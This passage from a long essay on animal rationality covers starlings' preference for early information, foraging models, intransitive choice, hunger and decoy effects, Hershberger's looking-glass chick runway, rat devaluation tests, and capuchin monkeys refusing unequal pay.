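In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) repeated the task with wild-caught starlings. Each bird had up to 420 trials a day. In 280 of them only one option was available, which made the bird learn about both, and in the other 140 it could choose. Ten seconds after pecking, the bird got two small food pellets or nothing, and the next trial began after a 25-second pause. Over the last three of ten sessions, the six birds in the analysis chose the informative option 99.9% of the time.

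The experimenters then made the informative option give food less often. The birds went on choosing it when it gave food on 15% of trials, and then on 10%, though at 10% they got four-fifths less food than the other option would have given them. At 5% they still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, but they differed so much from one another that this could have been chance. They switched to the other option only when the informative one never gave food.

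The starlings evidently knew what the colours meant, so a false belief about them does not explain why they chose the option with less food. When the experimenters let them choose directly between two colours, the birds took the colour that signalled food over the uninformative colours in 83% to 89% of trials, and took the colour that signalled no food in only 4% to 6%.

Six starlings and eight pigeons are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to have produced preferences this close to 100%. Other species behave similarly. The 2025 paper *Do goldfish like to be informed?* cites studies in which humans, several other mammals and several birds preferred an option that signalled what was coming, although they could not use the information and sometimes gave up a good deal for it.

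### When the informative option would be better

Vasconcelos and his co-authors think the preference makes sense for an animal that hunts. A predator that sees its prey disappear down a hole stops chasing it and looks for other prey, but a starling in the experiment has to wait the full ten seconds even after it sees the colour that means no food is coming.

A short calculation shows what the freedom to leave is worth. Suppose that a forager needs *s* seconds on average to find a prey and that a full chase lasts *t* seconds. It catches the informative kind of prey with probability *p*, and it knows at the start of the chase whether it will succeed. If it gives up hopeless chases at once, it spends *s* + *pt* seconds per prey on average, and catches

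*p* / (*s* + *pt*)

prey per second. It catches the uninformative kind with the higher probability *q* but must always chase to the end, which gives

*q* / (*s* + *t*).

The informative prey is the better one if *p*(*s* + *t*) is greater than *q*(*s* + *pt*), or, after rearranging, if

*s* < *pt*(1 − *q*) / (*q* − *p*).

With the numbers from the experiments, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and *t* = 10, the right-hand side is about 3.33 seconds. A forager that finds new prey faster than that ought to take the informative kind, even though that kind escapes four times out of five. In the cage, where the bird cannot leave, the informative option yields *p*/(*s* + *t*), which is always less than the other option's *q*/(*s* + *t*).

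| Search time (seconds) | Informative, free to leave (meals per minute) | Uninformative (meals per minute) | Informative, unable to leave (meals per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 3.33 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

In the laboratory, the pause between trials corresponds to search time. It lasted 10 seconds for the pigeons and 25 for the starlings, and the table shows that at either value the informative option is worse even for a bird that is free to leave. If that option gives food on only 10% of trials, as it did when the starlings were still choosing it, it is better only when the search time is below 1.25 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues write in their abstract that the birds' preferences would maximize gains if the information were usable, but on these figures that is true only where food is very easy to find.

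### Leaving the search out

Their own model avoids the difficulty by dropping *s*. They borrow an idea from learning theory, that an animal finds a signal attractive to the extent that it predicts more food than the surroundings do in general. Search time lowers the food expected from the surroundings, but equally for both options. If the bird's preference depends on the ratio of the two attractions, search time cancels out.

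Without *s*, the informative option is worth *p*/*pt*, which is 1/*t*, and the uninformative one is worth *q*/*t*. The ratio between them is 1/*q*, or 2 in these experiments. (The full calculation also includes the time needed to eat the prey, which brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it.) Surprisingly, the ratio doesn't depend on *p*, which explains why the starlings hardly cared whether the informative option gave food on 20% of trials or 10%. The formula also implies that a bird should be indifferent if the uninformative option *always* gives food, since 1/*q* is then 1. Consistent with this, pigeons did not prefer certain food to an informative option that gave food half the time.

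The model predicts the strength of the preference less well. Birds that split their choices 2 to 1 would take the informative option two-thirds of the time, but the starlings almost always took it.

A bigger gap in the argument is that learning theory explains how a bird might come to ignore search time, but not why a bird that ignores it would do well. A better reason is that prey in the wild mostly turn up one at a time, as Vasconcelos and his co-authors point out, so the forager has to decide whether to chase this one or keep looking. It ought to chase if the chase will bring more food per second than its foraging does on average. The informative prey brings 0.2 meals for an average chase of 2 seconds, or 0.1 per second, and the uninformative prey brings 0.5 meals in 10 seconds, or 0.05 per second. Search time affects the overall average, and so how choosy the forager should be, but it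 never reverses the ranking of the two prey.

A bird that values each prey by the food it brings per second of chasing therefore chooses correctly when prey come singly, however long the search. It goes wrong when the search is long and it is offered two prey at once, because it should then consider that the richer option saves it another search. The calculation with *s* describes what a bird ought to do in that unusual situation, while the paper's model, on this reading, describes a rule that suits the usual one.

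Some of the starling data fit this reading. When offered one option at a time, the birds pecked sooner at the one they later preferred. The experimenters could use the average delay over the previous 64 single-option trials to predict which option a bird would take when it had both. We would expect this if a choice between two options is just a race between two responses, each of which evolved for prey that come one at a time. But the delays show only that the birds were keener on the informative option, and they would be equally keen if the colours had some other appeal.

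### Wanting to know, and wanting good news

One such appeal is that the bird wants information and has a true belief about which key provides it. This rationalizing explanation would make the choice intelligible even though the bird ends up with less food.

Birds' preference for a signal does not seem to increase with the amount of information it gives. A signal removes the most uncertainty when food comes on half of trials. It then provides one bit of information, compared with 0.72 bits when food comes on 20% of trials and 0.47 bits when it comes on 10%. If starlings wanted information, their preference for the signal should have weakened as the experimenters lowered the probability of food, but it did not. An earlier experiment from Zentall's laboratory gives better evidence, because both options gave food equally often and differed only in whether they gave a signal. Pigeons chose the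 option with the signal 98% of the time when food came on 12.5% of trials, but only 68% of the time when it came on 87.5%, although the signal removes the same amount of uncertainty in both cases.

This looks more like an attraction to good news. Psychologists call a signal a *conditioned reinforcer* when it has come before food so reliably that it becomes rewarding in itself. Zentall and his collaborators proposed that the food colour attracts pigeons in this way, while the colour that rules out food does little to deter them. They added that good news may have more effect when it is unexpected, an idea called *contrast*. The pigeon's chance of food rises by 80 percentage points when the food colour appears and falls by only 20 when the other colour appears.

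Contrast alone cannot explain the preference, because the falls come four times as often as the rises and together exactly cancel them. The account works only if one large improvement counts for more than four small disappointments. The evidence is also mixed on whether rarity matters. The experiment with equal payoffs suggests that it does, but Stagner and colleagues found that the preference did not depend on the overall chance of food or on how often the food signal appeared.

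Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to separate these accounts with a second experiment on new birds. For one group, they removed the colour that signalled food. If food was coming, the key went dark for ten seconds, and if not, it showed the usual colour for no food. They reasoned that contrast depends on a conspicuous signal that food is coming, whereas a bird that has learned the task can infer this from the missing colour. These birds preferred the richer option at first but switched after a few sessions, so they got less food as they learned the task. They ended up choosing the informative option 98% of the time, just like the control group.

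The authors take this as evidence against contrast. But a key that stays dark after a peck is also a signal, and food always followed it. The birds may have taken a few sessions to learn this because the keys were also dark between trials, when no food came. If they did learn it, they could have come to treat the dark key as a sign that food was coming.

For another group, the experimenters kept both colours but moved the ten-second wait in front of them. The bird chose, waited, saw the colour and pecked it, and then got food or nothing straight away. The colours were as reliable as before and the food colour was as rare, yet these starlings took the informative option less than 1% of the time. So a reliable signal attracts starlings only if it comes early. The foraging account predicted this, since news that comes at the end of a chase saves no time. We should also expect it if the food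 colour is a conditioned reinforcer, because a reward that comes ten seconds after a choice strengthens the choice less than an immediate one.

Conditioned reinforcement and the foraging account are largely compatible. Birds may learn to choose the informative option because an early signal of food rewards them, and they may have evolved to learn this way because it helps them abandon hopeless chases. The experiment does not show whether the birds also have a motive. A devaluation test, which makes an outcome unwanted and checks whether the animal still works for it, would at least show whether the birds' interest in the colours depends on wanting the food.

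### Three meanings of "rational"

Vasconcelos and his co-authors call the starlings' behaviour irrational and then explain why it makes sense. They can do both because researchers in different fields mean different things by "rational". Alex Kacelnik, who worked on both the starlings and the honeybees, has distinguished three meanings. Philosophers and psychologists call beliefs and acts rational if the agent arrives at them by reasoning. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent, as they would be if it were maximizing some quantity, no matter which. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximizes fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal passes on, across the circumstances in which its species evolved.

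The biologist's meaning of "rational" belongs with normative explanation. The philosopher's is closer to rationalizing explanation, though an agent can act on a belief and a desire without much reasoning. The economist's test is consistency, which explains very little on its own, since a creature could consistently pursue a harmful goal. The starlings do well by this test, because they almost never wavered between the two options and they ranked the colours sensibly. They failed to maximize food in the cage, but an economist could say that they were willing to give up some food for early news.

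Other animals seem to fail the economist's test itself. The test includes *transitivity*, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. It also includes the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding an inferior third option should not change the agent's preference between the first two. Researchers have reported violations in honeybees, jays and hummingbirds, among others.

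*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show that an animal can break both rules while getting food at the highest possible rate. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the model needs only two premises. The options an animal sees now must indicate what it will find soon, and at least one option must take a different amount of time to eat from the others.

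A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these premises can lead to a cycle. An animal that spends time on one item loses the energy it could have gained elsewhere, so the item's worth is its energy minus this loss. The table gives that worth in a poor place, where the animal can expect to gain 0.5 units of energy a second afterwards, and in a rich one, where it can expect 0.9.

| Item | Energy | Seconds to eat | Worth in a poor place | Worth in a rich place |
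|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Small | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Suppose that large and small items occur together only in rich places, and the other two pairs only in poor ones. The animal ought to take the large item over the medium one, the medium over the small, and the small over the large. An observer who saw only the items would conclude that the animal's preferences were inconsistent.

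Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis as finding "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in the results, because there are more than three options once we count what each is likely to lead to. A small item in a rich place and the same item in a poor place are different prospects, and an animal that ranks the prospects consistently breaks no rule of rational choice. But an experimenter sees only the items, so she can easily mistake a good choice for a bad one.

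*Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) presents an earlier model that reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. An option the animal passes up today may still be available tomorrow as insurance against a run of bad luck, and this can change which of the other options it ought to take now. Both models show what could happen. To show that a real jay or hummingbird behaves this way, someone would have to change what one item predicts about the next and see whether the animal's choices change accordingly.

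### Decoys and hunger

Experimenters have done something like this for hunger, another hidden difference between choices. Human shoppers sometimes change their minds between two products when a seller adds a third that nobody wants, which psychologists call a *decoy*. Researchers can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which also feeds it if the options are food.

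In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik suspected that this had misled people who work with animals. They gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both options gave the same amount of food per second of delay, and each of two decoys gave half that amount. But one decoy gave much bigger portions, so the birds that trained with it had eaten more by the time they made their choices.

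The experimenters first left out the decoys and imitated their effect by giving the birds extra food. The less the birds had eaten, the more strongly they preferred the larger meal. When the experimenters brought in the decoys and let the birds' intake differ, preferences tended to shift in the same direction (*p* = 0.06). When they topped up the birds' food so that intake was equal, the difference disappeared (*p* = 0.68). The most direct evidence came from comparing choices within the same treatment, where a bird was equally well fed whether or not the decoy was on offer. In that comparison, the decoy made no detectable difference. With about six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a small decoy effect, but it showed no sign of the large shifts that would be a problem for biologists.

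Hunger could explain the change in preference in two ways, neither of which involves a failure of reasoning. In the normative explanation, hunger is the state of the bird's reserves. A bird with low reserves benefits more from extra food, so it loses more by taking the poorer option and ought to take that option less often. In the rationalizing explanation, hunger is a desire, and a bird that wants food less may attend less to the choice. Schuck-Paim and colleagues consider both explanations and cannot say which is right, though the better-fed birds took longer to start pecking, which suggests weaker motivation.

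The paper then reinterprets an experiment on grey jays, which store food for later. The jays could take one raisin from a short way inside a tube or go further in, at more apparent risk, for three. Jays that had earlier chosen between two identical single raisins were more willing to take the risk than jays that had chosen between one raisin and three, which the original researchers interpreted as a bias. But the first group had collected only about 25 raisins by then, compared with about 62 for the second, so it had more reason to take a risk. Nobody had controlled for this difference, so the reinterpretation is only a possibility, and the paper does not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in the literature.

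Some inconsistency may also be noise. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, who made several cyclic choices among foods when she was full. She seems to have faced most pairs only twice in that condition, so the cycles may have arisen just because she liked some foods about equally and hardly cared which one she got.

Hunger does not explain the starlings' preference for the informative option so easily. Each bird had both options in front of it at the same moment, and in this task a hungry bird has more reason to choose the one with more food.

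### Which "ought" counts?

The starling therefore ought to choose the uninformative option in the cage, but favouring prey whose escape was obvious early may have been right in the circumstances in which starlings evolved.

The second standard should not be used to excuse the choice in the cage, because these birds had ample opportunity to learn that they could not leave. A starling that completed all of its first ten sessions had sat through the colour that signalled no food more than a thousand times in the single-option trials alone. When the signals came late, starlings almost always took the richer option, so they could respond to how often each option gave food. The choice is an error, and the bird gets less food because of it. The foraging account, if it is correct, explains why starlings have a rule that leads to this error, as with the duckling that follows a person.

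*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* similarly distinguishes cases where natural selection causes irrational behaviour indirectly from cases where it may favour the behaviour itself. The starlings' preference is an indirect case, because selection favoured a rule and the loss of food is a side effect. The cyclic choices McNamara describes are a direct case, because the animal gains by each choice and only looks inconsistent. Calling both behaviours "adaptive" hides the fact that only the starlings lose food.

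Like a new currency for the honeybee, the claim that the rule evolved for the reason given needs a successful new prediction and independent support. The starling experimenters have a good prediction in the group that got its signals late, though conditioned reinforcement can accommodate that result too. There is less independent support. The experimenters did not measure how often wild starlings abandon a prey item or how long they take to find another. The explanation based on chasing prey also fits pigeons poorly, since they live largely on seeds. A pigeon may still leave a patch of ground as soon as it sees only husks, which would have the same effect in the model, but someone would have to show that this happens often enough to matter.

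Research on monkeys has the same gap. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that choices that break economic rules can be biologically rational, but leaves to future research whether the biases occur in the wild and how they affect fitness.

Adding a third key to the starlings' cage would test the main assumption directly. If pecking it ended the wait and started the next trial, a bird following the rule that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe should peck it whenever the colour for no food appears. If the birds waited out the ten seconds instead, the comparison with an abandoned chase would be doubtful. With the key in place, experimenters could vary the pause between trials. With 2-second pauses, the bird would do better with the informative option, but with 25-second pauses that option would give it only about half as much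 food as the other. Only birds that weigh search time should change their preference somewhere in between.

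## Chicks that chase food that recedes, and rats that stop working for food

The starlings may have pecked the informative key because they wanted food and believed something about the key, or because an early signal of food attracts them whatever they believe. Two older experiments show how to tell such explanations apart. In one, chicks ran towards a food cup, and their running made it move away. In the other, rats pressed a lever less after they came to find the food it used to deliver disgusting.

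### The looking-glass runway

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an alley in which photocells tracked a chick's shadow and a motor moved a food cup in whichever direction the chick moved. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for twenty chicks and half as far for twenty others. The first group could reach the food only by walking away from it, as Alice must do to reach things in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*.

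We can measure distances from the one spot in the alley where chick and cup can meet. When a chick in the first group is *x* from that spot, the cup is 2*x* from it on the same side, so the gap between them is *x*. The chick can close the gap only by turning its back on the cup and walking to the meeting place while the cup catches up. If the cup is 7.6 centimetres away and the chick runs 10 centimetres towards it, the gap grows to 17.6 centimetres. In the second group, the cup is *x*/2 from the meeting place, between it and the chick. Each step towards the cup closes the gap by half a step, so the chick has to walk twice as far to reach the food as it would if the cup stayed still.

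For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. The others stood inside a bottomless box with the cup attached to its wall, so everything they could see moved together. The chicks were about five days old when testing began and had already learned to eat from the cup while it stood still. Each had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. Hershberger started them close to the cup and moved them further back after four successes in a row.

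| What moved | Distance moved | Trials on which the chick reached the food | Average time per trial | Success afterwards with a stationary cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | Twice the chick's | 22% | 52 seconds | 97% |
| Cup only | Twice the chick's | 35% | 48 seconds | 100% |
| Everything in view | Half the chick's | 94% | 10 seconds | 96% |
| Cup only | Half the chick's | 99% | 4 seconds | 100% |

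The chicks in the bottom two rows coped with a moving cup, so the movement alone was not the problem. The others were not slow or listless either, and some ran so fast that they slipped and fell. When everything in view moved twice as far as the chick, five of the ten chicks never got beyond the nearest starting place, and they reached the food on fewer than one trial in ten. The more active of them chased the cup to the end of the alley, where a switch turned off the light. Hershberger put them back and they chased it again, up to five times in a trial.

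The last column shows that the chicks went to a stationary cup almost without fail, even though they had just had a hundred trials in an alley where approaching the cup drove it away. If they had learned this, they should have hesitated in front of the stationary cup or backed away from it.

Hershberger explains the chase with the psychologist William Powers's theory that an animal acts to make what it perceives match what it intends to perceive, much as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. A chick approaching a cup is trying to make the cup look larger. Stepping forward normally does this, so the difference between the size it sees and the size it intends to see shrinks as it walks. In the reversed alley, each step makes the cup look smaller, so the difference grows and the chick keeps running. On this account, the chick selects what to approach, but its steps follow automatically.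 It has something like a desire, but no belief about which steps will satisfy it.

One bird, Chick No. 3, found a way to reach the food even though everything it could see moved. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape, fixed above the cup, appeared in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on all but six of its last sixty trials. Hershberger compares it to a typist with a wrongly labelled keyboard, who types well enough if she doesn't look at the keys. When the chick lowered its head too early or too late, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did, but it soon stopped and went back to sidestepping.

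The chicks that saw only the cup move did better at first. For them the tape was on the wall of the alley, at the meeting place. They learned to walk to it, turn round and eat, but after some days they began to turn too soon and chase the cup. Hershberger describes them ambling away from the cup, pecking at the wall "with pretended interest", and suddenly wheeling round to lunge at it. This sounds like a trick, which would require the chick to believe that it could catch the cup off guard. Hershberger's other description doesn't require that belief. The tape and the cup both attracted the chick, and as it neared the tape, the cup got nearer too and became harder to resist. The supposed trick also made the chicks' results worse, but they kept doing it.

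### Two criteria

We can still say that the chicks ran because they wanted food and believed that running would get it. But Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, warns against a "libertine procedure" in which an observer invents a belief and a desire to explain each act separately. The observer might say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, or because it was hungry and thought the treetop was edible. Because the observer can invent a new pair for the next act, the first pair predicts nothing. Bennett proposes tying an animal's beliefs to what it can sense, and assuming that its desires stay the same unless something observable, such as a large meal, has changed them.

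Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, similarly complained that Dennett and the zoologist Donald Griffin both accepted that some behaviour should not be described in terms of beliefs and desires, but gave inadequate guidance on which. The larva of the caddis fly, for example, builds a case out of pieces of leaf. If someone cuts the front off the case, the larva cuts new pieces in unusual shapes and restores the original staggered pattern. Griffin thought this flexibility suggested intentional action. Heyes replied that people reach for such descriptions too easily, since they also see intentions in films of moving triangles and circles.

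In 1990 Heyes and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard, which they restate and defend in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995). They would explain an animal's act by a belief that the act causes a certain result and a desire for that result only if experiments show that the act depends on both. An experimenter can change what the act causes, give the animal time to learn this, and see whether the act changes. She can also make the result unwanted and see whether the animal stops.

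Each criterion is weak without the other. A chick that has just eaten its fill will presumably ignore the cup, but that could be because hunger switches an automatic response on and off. And an act can come to fit its consequences without any desire for them, if rewards strengthen whatever the animal did just before.

The chase fails the belief criterion, because most of the chicks kept approaching the food even though the alley reversed the effect of approaching. Chick No. 3's sidestepping more plausibly had a motive, because the bird adopted it in the alley, where it worked. But Hershberger did not make the food unwanted, so his experiment cannot show whether the chick sidestepped because it wanted to eat or only out of a routine that happened to end in food.

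### Rats that go off their food

A devaluation test can separate these possibilities. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) was the first to report one that made rats averse to the food they had worked for. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it had eaten one of the two foods, which gave it an aversion to that food. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the pellets pressed less than those averse to the other food.

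The argument depends on the lever delivering nothing during this test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat with no idea what the lever did would have pressed it, got a disgusting mouthful and pressed less from then on. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty. The second food rules out the simpler explanation that illness had just made the rats sluggish, because both groups had been ill.

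A sceptic could still suggest that the lever reminded the rats of pellets and the thought put them off, without any belief that pressing causes pellets to arrive. Experimenters can test this by delivering pellets just as often when the rat has not pressed. Pressing is then still paired with pellets but doesn't affect how many the rat gets. A rat that presses because it believes pressing causes pellets should press less, while one that only associates the lever with pellets has no reason to.

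The pressing in this experiment looks like what Butterfill calls purposive action rather than a response that associations explain. But in 1982 Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing after they had acquired the aversion. Someone watching a single press could not tell the two kinds of rat apart. A rat with little training presses partly because it wants the pellets. After long training, the lever itself seems to be enough to make the rat press, which psychologists call a habit. Pressing needs an error explanation when the rat would refuse the food, though the habit did the rat no harm as long as it liked the pellets.

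Other experimenters have had mixed success in repeating Adams's result. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) reports the opposite finding. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues used a gentler method, making the rats less hungry. This had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. After long training, even that experience made no reliable difference until the last study, which gave the rats more of it. Long training seems to make a rat's pressing less sensitive to what the rat wants, but not always insensitive.

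The rule for delivering food also matters. If each press has the same chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses faster gets more pellets, but if a pellet becomes available only after some unpredictable time, pressing faster gains the rat very little. Devaluation has tended to reduce pressing more under the first arrangement, even with the same kind of lever and food. So no fixed number of presses turns an act into a habit in every setting, and researchers need to test an animal in a particular setting before claiming that it acts from habit there.

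A failed devaluation test can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson imagine a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. The rats press as before, and she wrongly concludes that desire has nothing to do with their pressing. Dickinson and a colleague, G. R. Dawson, found that the switch from hunger to thirst does change pressing, but only in rats that have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, a rat apparently has not learned what the solution is worth to it when thirsty, so making it thirsty does not change its desire for the solution.

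### Does failure in an unnatural alley prove anything?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the two criteria. According to Heyes and Dickinson, Allen and Bekoff's first point was that nobody can test a hypothesis about a belief in isolation. If a chick doesn't behave as the hypothesis predicts, its defender can always suppose that the chick has another belief or a different desire. Heyes and Dickinson accept this point, and defend their criteria as practical guides to be weighed with other evidence.

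Allen and Bekoff also thought that the criteria took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Chicks did not evolve among food cups that retreat at twice the chicks' speed, so it is hard to see why failing in the looking-glass alley should count against the idea that chicks usually act on beliefs.

Heyes and Dickinson reply that behaviour in natural surroundings is useless as evidence of belief, because evolution has fitted animals' automatic responses to those surroundings, so the responses look sensible there. A chick will walk up to a stationary cup whether or not it has any belief about walking. The only way to tell whether an animal has such a belief is to put it where its usual behaviour no longer has its usual result.

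This seems right, but it doesn't follow that every such situation is a fair test. When everything in view moved, the chick had to overcome a reversal of everything it saw. A cyclist whose handlebars suddenly worked backwards would fall off even if she knew exactly what they did and where she wanted to go. Similarly, those chicks may have had a correct belief about how to reach the food but lacked the control to act on it. The chicks that saw only the cup move are better evidence. They could steer normally by the walls, yet they went back to chasing the cup even after reaching the food many times by walking away from it.

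Allen and Bekoff also objected that the chicks reached the food on roughly 30% of trials, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson answer with a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. The pigeon pecked at the signal, as pigeons do. The experimenters then cancelled the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, so the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. Their record shows two full cycles in forty trials.

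If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but it revived the pecking. This is strong evidence about the pigeon, though Heyes and Dickinson can apply it to the chicks only by analogy. Hershberger's own figures support their case more directly. The 30% is an average over birds that varied widely, and the five that did worst got food on only about 9% of trials. The chicks that had learned to use the tape also resemble the pigeon, because they succeeded at walking away for a while and then went back to chasing.

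Allen and Bekoff also suggested that a state such as a predator's "search image" of its prey might count as belief-like even if it did not produce behaviour that was rational given its content. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then distinguish it from a state with no content. Their reply is persuasive when the aim is to explain a puzzling act, because a belief that does not make the act intelligible cannot provide a rationalizing explanation of it, even if the belief is real and caused the act.

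Allen also suggests looking for evidence in how animals cope with misleading appearances. *Intentionality*, a paper that grew out of a 1992 summer school, describes low-ranking male vervet monkeys that were each caged with an infant. The males were less aggressive to the infant when they could see its mother behind clear glass than when a metal sheet or a one-way mirror hid her. Once released, the females attacked males according to what they had seen, including through the mirror. After a few such experiences, males caged with a one-way mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and a male might just have learned to associate the mirror with being attacked. But the males made the kind of change that Hershberger's chicks failed to make, and did so in a situation closer to their ordinary social life.

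### Following a marker

If no belief about walking guides the chick, something else must start its approach and steer it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that living things generally respond to *markers*. A marker is a physical sign that is distinct from the goal of an act but reliably accompanies it, so an organism can use the sign to reach the goal. Blood platelets, for instance, cannot detect a wound, but they respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. Other markers stop an act. A full stomach helps end a meal hours before all the nutrients have reached the tissues. An animal that kept eating until they arrived would badly overeat.

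Mistakes are possible because a marker can appear without the thing it usually indicates. A fatty deposit in an artery may expose the same amino acids as a wound does, and the resulting clot can block the artery. Toads approach a rectangle that moves along its long axis, as a worm does. Hill and colleagues call such behaviour goal-directed, but they distinguish this from the claim that the organism *has* a goal. They leave experiments to determine whether beliefs and desires, or something much simpler, produce the behaviour in a given case.

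They do not discuss the looking-glass alley, but their account fits it well with one adjustment. The sight of the cup makes the chick head towards it and guides it there, and getting food in its beak should end the approach. In the alley, the cup stays in view but the chick seldom gets the food. The adjustment is that the cup really does contain food, whereas the toad's rectangle was a false sign. The chick goes wrong because moving towards the food no longer brings it closer. Elsewhere, a chick ought to approach a reliable sign of food, and one that speeds up after a fleeing insect may well catch it.

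Some evidence suggests that chicks do not have to learn this response by being rewarded for it. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had never walked up to food or pecked it. When a lit key regularly came before food or water, the chicks approached it and made the feeding or drinking movements typical of their species, but they did not when it came before sand. They could not have learned from experience that approaching food is how to get it. Crediting them with an inborn belief that it is would add nothing to the prediction that chicks approach whatever signals food.

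In a related paper, *Biological mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026) explain what makes such behaviour a mistake. Roughly, an organism makes a mistake when it does something that, in the environment it is in, threatens its own proper functioning or that of one of its parts or a group it belongs to. Running after the cup is something the chick does, whereas starving in an empty alley would be a "mere failure", because it would happen to the chick. A mistake need not be avoidable. Hens will sit on golf balls, apparently because they cannot tell the balls from eggs well enough, and Oderberg and colleagues still count this as a mistake.

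This definition lets us explain the chase as an error without mentioning the chick's mind. Because it leaves out the mind, it cannot replace the two criteria. A person who drinks from the wrong bottle because she misread the label also makes a biological mistake, but hers has a good rationalizing explanation.

Under the theory of markers, the chick and the rat with long training do differ. Hill and colleagues point out that animals can acquire markers by experience and lose them when the expected reward stops coming. The rat's lever is an acquired marker, so if pressing it kept producing pellets the rat found disgusting, even a rat with a strong habit should eventually stop. The chicks had a hundred trials to stop chasing the cup, and even Chick No. 3 stopped only when it wasn't looking.

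## A monkey that refuses cucumber, and a chimpanzee that points to the larger dish

The tests on the chicks and rats show whether an act depends on a belief and a desire at all. Often several motives would explain the same act, and an experimenter has to find out which of them the animal has. She can use *control conditions*, versions of the experiment that remove what one motive depends on and keep what the others depend on. These are most useful when one explanation is so appealing that people hardly look for another.

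Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal's *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003) is famous for attributing such a motive to monkeys. Brosnan handed a brown capuchin monkey a small stone, and if it put the stone back in her palm within a minute, she gave it a piece of cucumber. A second monkey, behind mesh in the next compartment, took turns with the first. Capuchins eat cucumber readily, but when given a choice, they took a grape instead at least nine times out of ten.

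Five females went through four conditions, with 50 trades each per condition. According to Arab News' *Monkeys Know Life Isn't Fair, and It's Not Just Sour Grapes*, the monkeys completed 95% of trades when the partner also traded for cucumber, 60% when the partner traded for a grape, and 20% when the partner got a grape without handing over a stone. In the fourth condition there was no partner, and Brosnan piled up grapes in the empty compartment. In slightly under half of the failed trades the monkey kept the stone. In the rest she gave it back but would not take or eat the cucumber, and sometimes threw it out of the chamber.

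The motive that comes to mind is dislike of unequal treatment, which researchers call *inequity aversion*. Brosnan and de Waal cautiously proposed it, writing that their data could not determine the monkeys' precise motivations. CBS News quotes Brosnan as saying the monkeys "were not happy with me", and reports that she later said she couldn't really know what they felt.

### What refusing achieves

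If a monkey wants equal shares, throwing away the cucumber is a poor way to get them, because her partner keeps the grape. Suppose a piece of cucumber is worth 1 to her and a grape is worth 3, and her satisfaction is the value of her own food minus *k* times how far she is behind her partner. If she eats the cucumber, she is 2 behind and her satisfaction is 1 − 2*k*. If she refuses it, she is 3 behind and her satisfaction is −3*k*. Eating is better by 1 + *k*, so the more she minds being behind, the more reason she has to eat.

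Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, report that several critics made this objection. They also describe how refusing a bad deal could benefit an animal in the long run, by getting it a better deal next time or leading it to move on to a fairer partner. If capuchins evolved to refuse for this reason, their refusals would be a good policy applied where it does not work, like the starlings' preference for early news. But Brosnan never gave a monkey a grape for refusing, and in the free-grape condition all five monkeys refused more often late in a session than early on. We would expect monkeys to use a bargaining tactic less if it kept failing, though perhaps not within 25 trades.

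Someone who explains the refusal by a motive can still say that the monkey is protesting, or that she does not want to take part in such a deal. Either motive would make sense of the refusal, even though she loses food and falls further behind by refusing.

### Three motives and how to separate them

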